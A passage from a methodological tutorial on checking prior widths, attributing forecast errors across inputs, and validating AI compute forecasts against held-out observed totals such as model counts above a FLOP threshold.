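The simplest check is to double s and recalculate. If s starts at 0.3 and e is 0.1, doubling s raises the weight w from 0.90 to 0.97, so the prior width hardly matters. If e is 0.6 instead, w rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the forecaster should report results for both widths. The updated mean is most sensitive to the prior width when w is one half. If the evidence supports several distributions, the forecaster can run the model with each, as Borgonovo et al. (2021) discuss.

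The same check applies when the data concern the total instead of one input. Suppose actual compute turns out well below the forecast. If the inputs are independent, each one's share of the gap should be its variance divided by the total variance. With the original widths, that is 64% for availability and 36% for price. If the forecaster had given price a standard deviation of only 0.1, its share would be 6%, and nearly all of the gap would be attributed to availability. The forecaster could therefore keep a price prior that is too narrow even after the forecast has failed.

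### A procedure

The steps below combine these checks.

1. Rank the inputs twice, over their current ranges and over a common factor. Report elasticity and width separately, and look closely at any input that rises in the second ranking.
2. Compare each range with past forecasts of the same quantity at a similar horizon. Correct any bias before changing the width. If there are only a few past errors, borrow evidence from similar forecasts and state the safety factor.
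3. Ask several experts for distributions, starting with the inputs that ranked high in either test. Then ask about correlations between those inputs, using conditional questions.
4. Simulate all the inputs together. Run the model again with the correlations set to zero, and with the opposite sign where the sign is in doubt.
5. Compare the results with observed totals, such as chip shipments, company spending, the number of models above a threshold or, as in Epoch AI's check, power use. When a total doesn't match, consider the correlations and the model's structure as well as the widths.
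6. Research the inputs, or groups of inputs, with the highest value of information for their cost, then repeat from the first step.

Forecasters should keep some observed totals out of the fitting. With Kumar and Manning's model, for example, they could use the model count at 10²⁵ FLOP to adjust LMS and k, and keep the count at 10²⁶ FLOP as a test. Because the two counts are related, this test is weaker than one against next year's figures, but it can show immediately whether the adjusted k works closer to the frontier.
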